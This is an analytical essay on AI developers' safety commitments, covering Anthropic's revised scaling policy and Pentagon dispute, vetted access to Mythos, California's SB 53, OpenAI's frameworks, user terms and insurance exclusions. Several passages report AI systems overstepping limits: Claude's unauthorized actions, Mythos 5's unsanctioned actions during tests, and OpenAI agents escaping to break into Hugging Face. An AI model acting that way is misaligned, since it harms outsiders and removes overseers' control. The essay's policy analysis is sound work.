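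Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. In April it clarified that it might pause even where the policy doesn't require it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, says the company "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases. This is better than saying nothing, but nobody could show that Anthropic had failed to consider a pause.

Anthropic also changed who can check its work. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company, can now request an external review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. In July, however, Anthropic stopped promising to show the full reports to all staff with ordinary clearance and instead promised to show them to at least 200 employees. It said some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. That is plausible, but fewer people can now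 notice if the public version leaves out something important.

### Anthropic's case for the change

In its main argument, Anthropic wrote that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the cautious one will lose its ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models," Futurism reported.

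For this argument to hold, Anthropic's absence would have to do at least as much harm as its models do. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful developer creates a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and two careless rivals create 2% each, for a total of about 5%. If the careful developer stops, the total falls to about 4%. It returns to about 5% if the pause makes each rival's product half a percentage point more dangerous, because customers move to the rivals and useful safety research stops. A company with very good safety research could make that much difference, but any company would like to believe this about itself. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen."

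Anthropic (2026) gave two further reasons when it announced the policy. It had found the thresholds hard to apply, because a model could pass every quick test of biological knowledge and it would still be unclear whether the model would help a real attacker. It also said that some of the safeguards needed for later models might be impossible for one company. For example, it cited a report in which the research organization RAND found that security against the most capable governments is "currently not possible."

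Two weeks earlier, on February 10, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of a junior researcher at the company, but said that ability was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Under the old policy, crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to show that it had reduced the risk from a model with the wrong goals to an acceptable level. The new policy dropped the threshold.

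The timing was convenient for Anthropic, but Williams and Freund point out that the old policy had given the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. Such a rule may discourage honest assessments.

Anthropic told Business Insider that the change to its safety pledge reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

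### What the critics answered

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave his personal defense of it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might if rivals made no similar commitments. He conceded that readers could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast," and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

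A critic replying to the same essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on the forum LessWrong wrote that the impression had come from Anthropic's own staff. The critic said employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding and that outsiders should hold the company to it. This is one person's recollection, but it answers Karnofsky's point about the footnote, because a company can't rely on an exception that its own staff left out when they explained the promise.

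The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and now expected nothing from it "that would much interfere with business plans." Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, blamed the whole industry, telling Axios that the companies could have avoided the race by pushing to turn their voluntary promises into law.

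Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to prefer it, because they think an honest statement of a company's limits is better than a promise it won't keep. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments and skip the new reports. They also worry that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

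They are probably right that the footnote had already made the old promise conditional. But the old policy would have required Anthropic to announce that it was lowering its safeguards and explain why. Under the new one, it can continue development in a close race without breaking a promise. A public pledge works as a safety control mainly because breaking it is embarrassing, and Anthropic accepted that embarrassment before a pause could have cost it any sales.

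The change also works as a liability control, because a company that promises less is harder to accuse of deception.

A developer can pause without having pledged to. Anthropic paused in August 2026 after Claude's unauthorized actions, though its new policy hadn't promised that it would. OpenAI also paused that month, partly because of a commitment in its safety framework. Both pauses were short, so they don't show what either company would do if safety required it to stop for a year while a rival moved ahead.

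### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its usual terms for national-security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans." In January 2026, Hegseth directed his department to add "any lawful use" language to its AI contracts. At the February meeting, he gave Amodei three days to accept that language, and Anthropic refused on the second day. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this chronology from the later court opinion.

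On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk," although the Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought from another company. Anthropic learned of the determination by email the next day. On March 6, the department ered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by early September. The restrictions also cover contractors that use Claude for Pentagon work.

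The department argued that neither the military nor its suppliers could rely on a company that might "pull the plug" over its "ideological" views, as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported. An army has good reason to worry that a supplier could withdraw software in the middle of an operation, but a contract could require long notice before any withdrawal. The government also weakened its argument by simultaneously trying to work out how to adopt Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model.

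One can also reasonably argue that elected governments, not software companies, should decide which lawful weapons an army uses. Anthropic has to answer that a supplier may still choose what it sells, even if the customer may choose its weapons. The company also couldn't easily check what the military did with Claude on a classified network, so its restriction depended heavily on the department keeping to the contract.

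OpenAI quickly made its own deal for classified networks and said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns. Axios reported that critics said the agreement left broad room for military use, including surveillance of US citizens. If they are right, Anthropic's refusal did more to change which company supplied the model than to limit what the military could do with it.

### Two courts, two answers

The department relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's broader plans in March. On August 27, she ruled that the designation before her was "unlawful retaliation," according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). She wrote that the government couldn't impose "sweeping penalties based principally on Anthropic's critique of the Administration's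 views," as quoted in Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., considered the other designation, made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. In April it declined to suspend the designation during the case, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm," according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). On September 25 it ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a national-security risk.

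The rulings don't formally contradict each other, because they apply different laws. But the loss matters more to Anthropic's business than the win, since the Pentagon needs only one valid designation to exclude Claude. After one of Lin's rulings, senior official Emil Michael announced that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*.

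Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court on October 13 to rehear the case. The company argued that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that he had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The exclusion stands until the full court acts on the request, which was apparently still undecided on November 20. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse found that it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

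### What refusing cost, and what it may have earned

Anthropic may have lost more revenue from contractors than from the $200 million contract itself. After the September ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Suppose a contractor has 10,000 employees with Claude accounts, of whom 1,000 do Pentagon work. It has to keep Claude out of that work, but enforcing the separation is a nuisance and a mistake could endanger its contracts. If it cancels every account instead, Anthropic loses 10,000 users when the designation strictly required it to lose only 1,000.

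A company considering whether to refuse a government customer now has to weigh that loss as well as the loss of the contract. The next supplier asked to accept an "any lawful use" clause will probably find it harder to refuse, especially if it is smaller than Anthropic.

However, Claude's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after the refusal. Some people presumably downloaded it because they admired the company, but the ranking is very weak evidence that refusing is profitable. Many people who download a free app never pay for it or soon stop using it. Grok's downloads also jumped in January, while people were using it to undress strangers in images. Since downloads can rise whether or not a company restricts its product, they don't show that customers reward either choice.

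Anthropic's refusal is hard to reconcile with its reasoning about pauses. It had just argued that stopping helps nobody if competitors continue, and by that logic it should have signed, since a competitor took its place the same week. A pause could cost more, however, because it could affect the whole business, while the contract was with one customer. Supplying the tool for a use is also morally different from failing to prevent that use. Still, Anthropic kept the restriction when faced with a specific demand, although it had given up the pledge while the cost of keeping it was still hypothetical.

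### One model sold as two products

In April 2026, Anthropic considered its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at hacking for general release. It gave a small number of organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. On June 9, it released a model of the same class to the public, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

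Anthropic sold one underlying model as two products. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strict safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5, for selected partners, dropped some of them in areas such as cybersecurity, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, followed in November under the same arrangement.

Fable 5's safeguards work partly by switching models. According to legost.in's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 may answer requests that touch on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or copying the model's abilities into another system, and the user is supposed to be told. A student who asks how a toxin affects nerves may therefore get an answer from a good model rather than a refusal. The restriction on copying also protects Anthropic from competitors.

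In this case a safety control increased sales. Without the safeguards, Anthropic would have had to keep its best model from the public or release it with a risk it had called unacceptable two months earlier. That gives the company a strong reason to build good safeguards, but also to decide quickly that they are good enough. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company has since adjusted Fable 5's biology safeguards to reduce false alarms substantially. This is a welcome change for biologists as long as the safeguards still catch dangerous requests.

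The case for Mythos is that some people need what the safeguards block. A security engineer often has to write a working attack to prove that a flaw is serious, but a criminal would ask for the same attack in the same words. A filter based only on the wording of requests has to block both or allow both. Anthropic can help the engineer without helping everyone else by checking who is asking.

### Who gets the looser version

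Organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's announcement. In 2024, Anthropic published nonbinding plans for its ASL-3 safeguards, under which it would vet such customers for overall trustworthiness and whether their intended use was beneficial. It called this vetting a "compensating control," meaning that it makes up for the filter the company removes. Since then, its policy for sufficiently trusted users has relied on access limits and monitoring instead of the intensive attack testing it requires for a public product.

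Approval removes a filter, but customers must still follow Anthropic's usage policy, which prohibits fraud, incitement to violence and uses that could cause catastrophic harm. A hospital researcher who can ask Mythos about a dangerous virus is still forbidden to make a weapon with it. Because the filter no longer blocks some prohibited uses by approved customers, Anthropic has to detect those violations itself. According to legost.in, it now keeps business customers' traffic on this class of model for 30 days for safety purposes. This helps it investigate misuse but may deter customers with confidential data.

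### How vetting can fail

The most obvious danger is that Anthropic approves the wrong applicant. Suppose, hypothetically, that 5,000 organizations apply and ten are fronts for criminals or foreign spies. A review that catches 90% of the fronts and wrongly rejects 5% of honest applicants lets in one front and turns away about 250 honest organizations. A stricter review might stop the last front but reject 1,000 honest applicants. Anthropic's sales staff will hear complaints from rejected customers within days, while the front may go unnoticed until it attacks somebody. Commercial pressure will therefore tend to make the review more lenient unless the people who run it can ignore the sales figures.

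Criminals can also get access without applying, by stealing an approved customer's account. If the roughly 4,700 approved organizations in this example have 20 users each, there are 94,000 accounts. If thieves take over one in 10,000 of them each year, about nine criminals or groups get the less restricted model under an honest customer's name. An employee of an approved firm could misuse it too. Checking the organization once doesn't prevent either problem, so Anthropic has to keep checking who is logged in and whether their requests fit the approved work. For example, a security company that normally tests its clients' websites has no obvious reason to start studying a water plant's controls at three in the morning.

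The last risk can arise even with an honest user. Britain's AI Security Institute was about as trustworthy a user as Anthropic could hope for, yet Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected outsiders during the institute's tests. Vetting helps Anthropic assess the person giving the instructions, but the company still needs to limit which systems the model can reach.

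## Laws that hold companies to their published safety frameworks

Anthropic could weaken its safety pledge because it had written the pledge itself. But since January 1, 2026, a California law has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that doesn't follow its framework can be fined, so the exact wording of these frameworks, including their exceptions, now has legal consequences.

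### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangerous abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of them needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

The framework has an exception for competition. If a rival develops or releases a model at one of these levels without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that ability. It must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done and then judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support this.

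There is a sensible argument for this clause. Suppose a rival's model answers half of all requests for help with a dangerous virus, while OpenAI's answers one in a thousand. A determined attacker will use the rival's model, so OpenAI's strict filter may mostly inconvenience biologists. But OpenAI could answer a third of those requests and still be more protective than the rival. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared.

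OpenAI seems to have kept the clause. In August 2026 it said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It still used the April 2025 version on September 1, when it classed its model Astra as Critical for hacking, and on September 28 it said it was working on a framework for its newer practices.

However, OpenAI now has two frameworks. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has no clause about competitors, and named it as its official framework under the California law. OpenAI (2026) said the older document remained "the foundation" of its approach and included practices that go beyond legal requirements.

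### What California requires

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of the heavier duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The words "comply with" make a voluntary promise legally binding. The framework must describe how the developer tests for catastrophic risk, which thresholds it uses, what it does when a model crosses one, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must also cover the risks of using models inside the company.

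The law lets the company decide how strong a promise to make and change it later. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. With each new model, it must also publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments and how much outsiders were involved in them.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit certain crimes or cyberattacks unsupervised, or escape control. The definition doesn't cover harm that a chatbot does to many teenagers one at a time, so those cases depend on the consumer-protection and injury suits against OpenAI and Character.AI.

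Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The law excuses a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances, but it does not excuse failing to follow the framework on those grounds.

An employee whose job involves managing these risks can report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general or a federal authority, and the company may not retaliate. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report problems internally. The state attorney general enforces penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

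### Incidents that nobody has to report

A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, though the office will publish anonymized summaries each year from 2027.

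The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model or loss of control over one counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, but only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

California's reporting rules did not cover the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Nobody had been hurt, and the Iowa Attorney General's letter says the agent escaped by exploiting a software vulnerability, which isn't obviously the same as deceiving its developer. OpenAI disclosed the break-in anyway.

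In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. Developers would have to monitor such models for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose confidential information. OpenAI had opposed an earlier California safety bill, which was vetoed in 2024, and hadn't backed SB 53 until the governor signed it. It made its request in the last days of the legislative session, and The Next Web reported that this might be too late.

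The request would also affect OpenAI's competitors. Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells AI control systems, told Fortune (2026) that smaller developers may struggle to absorb costs that OpenAI can already afford. This is an advantage for OpenAI, but a rule that applies to every large developer also makes OpenAI's clause about careless rivals less necessary, because its large competitors would have to pay for safety measures too.

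### New York and the European Union

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. Lawmakers then amended it to follow California's law closely, but with a shorter reporting deadline and higher penalties for repeat violations.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to do so. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both still have to comply with the Act.

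| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU code of practice, under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main developers covered | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Nearly the same | Models presumed risky above 10^25 operations, whatever the revenue |
| Framework | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it | Send it to the EU's AI Office, follow it, and publish a summary where needed |
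| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a new oversight office | European Commission |
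| Enforceable from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |

An EU regulator can ask whether a framework is good enough, while California's attorney general can mainly ask whether the company published the required document, followed it and told the truth about it. In August 2025, OpenAI urged California to make the EU code and OpenAI's own testing agreements with the federal government part of any route to compliance (OpenAI (2025)). SB 53 makes a much smaller concession by letting a state office accept an equivalent federal rule in place of its own incident reporting.

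### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as having High hacking capability. This was a precaution, because OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, according to the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*.

Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards its framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

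The dispute is about one table in the Preparedness Framework. For a model with High hacking ability, its safeguards column includes "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment. These protect against a model that does harm on its own initiative, rather than a user who misuses it. They might include close monitoring or limits on which systems the model can reach.

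OpenAI said it needed these safeguards only if the model combined High hacking ability with "long-range autonomy," the ability to carry out something like a whole cyberattack without human direction. The framework's column of safeguards has no such condition. The phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" is in the neighboring column, which describes the risk.

OpenAI's reading has some basis. The risk column explains why the safeguards exist, and they would do little good on a model that can't act alone for long. The wording had also puzzled outsiders before the dispute began. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis from April 2025, listed misalignment safeguards among the requirements for High hacking ability but added the word "probably." That supports OpenAI's claim that the text was ambiguous, though the company then had ten months to fix it before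 the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

Another part of the framework supports the Midas Project's position. It lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the arguments OpenAI can use to show that its misalignment safeguards are sufficient. This suggests that a model's limited autonomy is a way to meet the requirement, so OpenAI would still have had to make that argument in a safeguards report. This might have taken little extra work, since the company says its internal Safety Advisory Group had already considered the model's autonomy.

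The evidence on autonomy is also disputed. OpenAI relied on substitute tests and expert judgment, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. In the system card, OpenAI promoted GPT-5.3-Codex as able to "take on long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution." A long programming job is much easier than an unsupervised cyberattack, so this description doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's position on autonomy. But marketing a model as autonomous makes it awkward for a company to tell a regulator that the model's autonomy is limited.

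An investigator would also need to know how widely OpenAI's own staff used the model, because the disputed safeguard applies to large-scale internal use, not to customer releases.

OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No public enforcement action appears to have followed.

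### Which framework counts

After the Hugging Face break-in, Calvin and the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, made a more serious accusation, telling Fortune (2026) that the models involved seemed to have reached the Critical level for hacking. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI apparently disagreed about the level, since it later described a different model, Astra, as its first at the Critical level.

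By then OpenAI had its second framework. It describes the top level of hacking ability in almost the same words as the Preparedness Framework, but it does not instruct OpenAI to halt development. Under it, OpenAI commits only to not deploying a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and may approve continued development when the risk is acceptable. If the critics were right about the models, OpenAI could have broken the Preparedness Framework without clearly breaking the second framework, which it had designated for California.

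The state could respond in two ways. First, OpenAI's newer framework says that the two documents "together" describe its practices, and it refers readers to the older one for details of how the company approves releases. A prosecutor could argue that this makes the older promises part of the framework. Second, the ban on misleading statements also covers statements outside the official framework. If OpenAI tells the public that it halts development at a certain point and then doesn't, that statement could be unlawful wherever it appears.

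### The incentive to promise less

Under SB 53, a developer that makes a specific safety commitment can face a more obvious legal problem than a less careful developer that makes a vague one. Suppose a developer promises to stop training within 24 hours of a serious warning but takes 30 hours. It has broken its framework. If another developer promises only to "take appropriate measures" and never stops training, it can say that it considered stopping inappropriate.

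Johnston described the law's minimum as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. A cautious lawyer would put the minimum in the official document and more ambitious promises elsewhere. OpenAI's two frameworks suggest that companies have noticed this incentive. Anthropic's revised policy also leaves the company with fewer promises it could break, although Anthropic gave other reasons for the change.

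Although weaker in some respects, the newer OpenAI document covers more harms than the Preparedness Framework. It starts at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, as California's SB 53 does, whereas the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also covers large-scale manipulation of public opinion, which OpenAI had dropped from the older framework. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include manipulation, so OpenAI presumably added it to satisfy the EU code, which the document is also meant to do.

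The best defense of SB 53 is that it lets the public see when a company weakens its safety commitments. A company that removes a safeguard from its official framework must publish the new text and its reasons, so customers, journalists and lawmakers can compare the versions. Before 2026, the company could have quietly ignored the old text. The requirement reveals little when a company's first official framework is already vague, because there is no stronger version to compare it with.

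Lawmakers could remove more of the incentive by setting minimum safeguards that apply regardless of what a company's framework says. OpenAI has asked California to require monitoring during training, which would set one such minimum. But a legislature may choose a measure that is out of date within a year, while California's current approach at least lets companies improve their methods without waiting for a new law.

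### Whether the fines are large enough

California's $1 million fine equals about 26 minutes of sales for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $600 million. Securing research is costly, as OpenAI found, so a developer that considered only California's fine could easily decide to skip a safeguard.

As in the Virginia and Florida lawsuits, the fine depends heavily on how a court counts violations. Suppose a promised safeguard costs $10 million, and the company thinks there is a 25% chance that the state will prove it was missing. If the failure counts as one violation, the expected fine is $250,000, far less than the cost of the safeguard. If each of 100 days without it counts separately, the expected fine is $25 million, and it is cheaper to buy the safeguard. No court seems to have decided which way of counting is right.

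A finding that a company broke its own safety framework could also cost the company more than the fine. Injured people could cite the finding as evidence of carelessness, investors could ask why they weren't told about the breach, and a customer such as a bank might choose another supplier. MLex reported that SpaceX included the California, New York and EU laws in its list of risks for investors, but the list is long, so this is weak evidence that the laws change anything.

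A company faces these further consequences only if the state learns of the violation and proves it. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits before passing SB 53, so the attorney general will often depend on the company's own reports or on an employee willing to come forward. The law's whistleblower protections may therefore deter violations more than a larger maximum fine would.

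## Contract terms, insurance and bills that limit liability

California's fines are small for a large developer, so a company that harms many people could lose more from their claims for damages. It can limit those claims in advance through its contracts and insure against some of the loss. OpenAI and Anthropic have also each promoted bills that would have weakened a legal check on developers.

### What customers agree to

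OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cover individuals who use ChatGPT outside Europe. OpenAI provides the service "as is," and the user accepts the risk of relying on its answers. OpenAI limits its liability to $100 or the amount the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Someone who paid $20 a month for those 12 months could therefore recover at most $240, even if a wrong answer about a tax deadline cost them $15,000.

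Users also agree not to join class actions and to take disputes to arbitration, unless they opt out within 30 days of opening an account. When 25 or more people with the same lawyers bring similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration firm handles them in batches of up to 50. Plaintiffs' lawyers have responded to bans on class actions by filing thousands of separate arbitrations, so that the company has to pay fees on each. Batching protects OpenAI from this tactic, because 1,000 claimants would generate only 20 sets of fees.

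OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make customers responsible for what its always-on agents, called dots, do on their behalf and for "providing oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences." Customers have to guess how much oversight is appropriate, and after an accident OpenAI's lawyers can argue that the customer should have provided more.

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, usually from a lawsuit by an outsider. OpenAI gives business customers one for claims that ChatGPT's output infringes copyright or other intellectual property. The service terms offer no similar promise for output that defames somebody or gives dangerous medical advice. Customers also lose the indemnity if they modify the output or combine it with other companies' products, as office workers often do. They lose it too if they switch off or ignore OpenAI's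 safety features, which gives them a financial reason to leave those features on.

Microsoft (2025) requires anyone who uses the consumer version of Copilot, its AI assistant, to cover the company's losses and legal fees from claims related to that use, whereas OpenAI requires this only of organizations. If a user posts Copilot's false account of a neighbor's bankruptcy and the neighbor sues Microsoft, the user could owe Microsoft its legal costs. Microsoft probably wouldn't try to collect, because doing so would look terrible.

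The table includes the damages cap in Microsoft's general Services Agreement and a summary of OpenAI's business terms by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to such documents.

| | OpenAI, individuals | OpenAI, businesses | Microsoft Copilot, individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most the company agrees to pay | $100 or 12 months' payments, whichever is greater | 12 months' payments | One month's fee, or $10 if the service is free |
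| Disputes | Arbitration, with 30 days to opt out | Arbitration | Arbitration for US users |
| Who answers for an agent's actions | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Who indemnifies whom | Individuals owe nothing | OpenAI covers intellectual-property claims over output, with exceptions | The user covers Microsoft |

### "For entertainment purposes only"

In April 2026, people noticed a line in the same Microsoft terms: "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only." Microsoft also told users not to rely on it for important advice. Android Authority's *Microsoft put the same disclaimer on Copilot that a psychic uses* (2026) pointed out that Microsoft had been heavily promoting Copilot for business.

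The contradiction is real but smaller than it looks, because the terms don't apply to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version that companies buy, unless a particular app adopts them. Office Watch's *Microsoft Calls Copilot “Entertainment Only” While Selling It as a Productivity Tool* fairly blamed Microsoft for the confusion, since the company gave two products with different contracts nearly the same name.

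Microsoft called the phrase "legacy language" from Copilot's origins in the Bing search engine and promised to change it, according to ITPro's *'That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today'*. Microsoft also told Windows Latest (2026) that Copilot is meant for all uses. The "legacy" explanation is only partly convincing. Similar wording does date from 2023, but Microsoft rewrote the terms in October 2025 and kept the line while adding sections on shopping and on tasks that Copilot performs for the user. Those tasks can include practical work, such as filling in a form, rather than entertainment.

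Disclaimers can protect a company from liability, as OpenAI's did when it defeated Mark Walters's defamation suit. But when a seller makes a specific promise in its advertising and disclaims it in small print, American courts often hold the seller to the promise. A plaintiff's lawyer can also easily use a disclaimer as evidence if it contradicts the way the company sells its product.

### When courts refuse the terms

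OpenAI's terms limit damages only as far as the law permits, and the law permits less when a product injures someone. California law governs the contract, and it bars companies from using contracts to escape responsibility for fraud, willful injury or breaking a statute. In April 2025, the California Supreme Court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* that caps on damages for willful injury are also invalid. California courts also generally refuse to enforce releases for gross negligence, an extreme lack of care. A company has a better chance of limiting what it owes for ordinary carelessness.

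Sellers generally can't disclaim strict liability to a consumer injured by a defective product. This gives companies another reason to argue that a chatbot isn't a product, a point on which the judge in the Garcia case and her critics disagreed.

Many plaintiffs never agreed to the terms. Parents who sue over a child's death usually have a claim of their own, and a state attorney general isn't a party to a user's contract with OpenAI. Minors can generally cancel their contracts. A judge can also reject terms that the company put behind an inconspicuous link, or that are so one-sided as to be unconscionable.

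OpenAI's terms are therefore likely to be most effective against claims by adults or businesses that have lost money. AI agents will probably cause mostly this kind of loss, so as companies sell more autonomous products, their contracts may protect them better than they have in cases about suicidal teenagers.

Even an unenforceable term can save a company money if customers believe it. In experiments with tenants, the legal scholar Meirav Furth-Matzkin found that people who read an unenforceable lease clause were more likely to give up a right they had. Similarly, a ChatGPT user who reads about the $100 cap may decide not to consult a lawyer.

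### Insurers write AI out of ordinary policies

Most American businesses buy general liability insurance, which pays when a company injures someone, damages property or commits certain other wrongs, such as libel. Older policies had no terms about AI, so they might cover the harm it causes. Insurers call this "silent" cover, and many dislike it because they never charged for it.

In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, a unit of the data company Verisk that writes standard policy wording, made three optional exclusions for generative AI available. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury," which includes libel. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third removes bodily injury and property damage from the part of a policy that covers finished products and completed work, according to Insurance Journal's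 *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

*Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a broad definition of generative AI, which covers any model that is trained on data and can create "content or responses." The exclusions apply to injuries "arising out of" such a system, a phrase that American courts often interpret broadly. If a restaurant used a chatbot to translate its menu, and the chatbot omitted peanuts from a dish's ingredients, a guest with an allergy could end up in hospital. Although the kitchen served the dish, the insurer could argue that the injury arose out of the translation and refuse to pay.

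The insurer W. R. Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. It removes coverage for claims over almost any use of AI, and even for a policyholder's failure to notice that someone else's material was AI-made.

By July 2026, nobody seemed to know how many insurers had adopted the exclusions. Joe Lam, who helped write the standard forms at Verisk, told Insurance Journal he didn't know. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expected rapid adoption but thought some insurers would charge more for AI risks instead. An insurer that excludes AI risks will lose some customers, because nearly all of them use AI.

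Insurers have good reasons to be nervous about covering AI. AI-related lawsuits rose 978% from 2021 to 2025, according to a study by the insurance broker Gallagher. Insurers also normally rely on policyholders having accidents at different times. But if 10,000 businesses use the same model and an update makes it give dangerous advice, they could all make claims in the same month.

The largest developers also have trouble buying enough insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one of its sources said the figure was much lower. $300 million is only slightly more than the Florida jury's award against Tesla over one crash.

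### When insurance makes a company more careful

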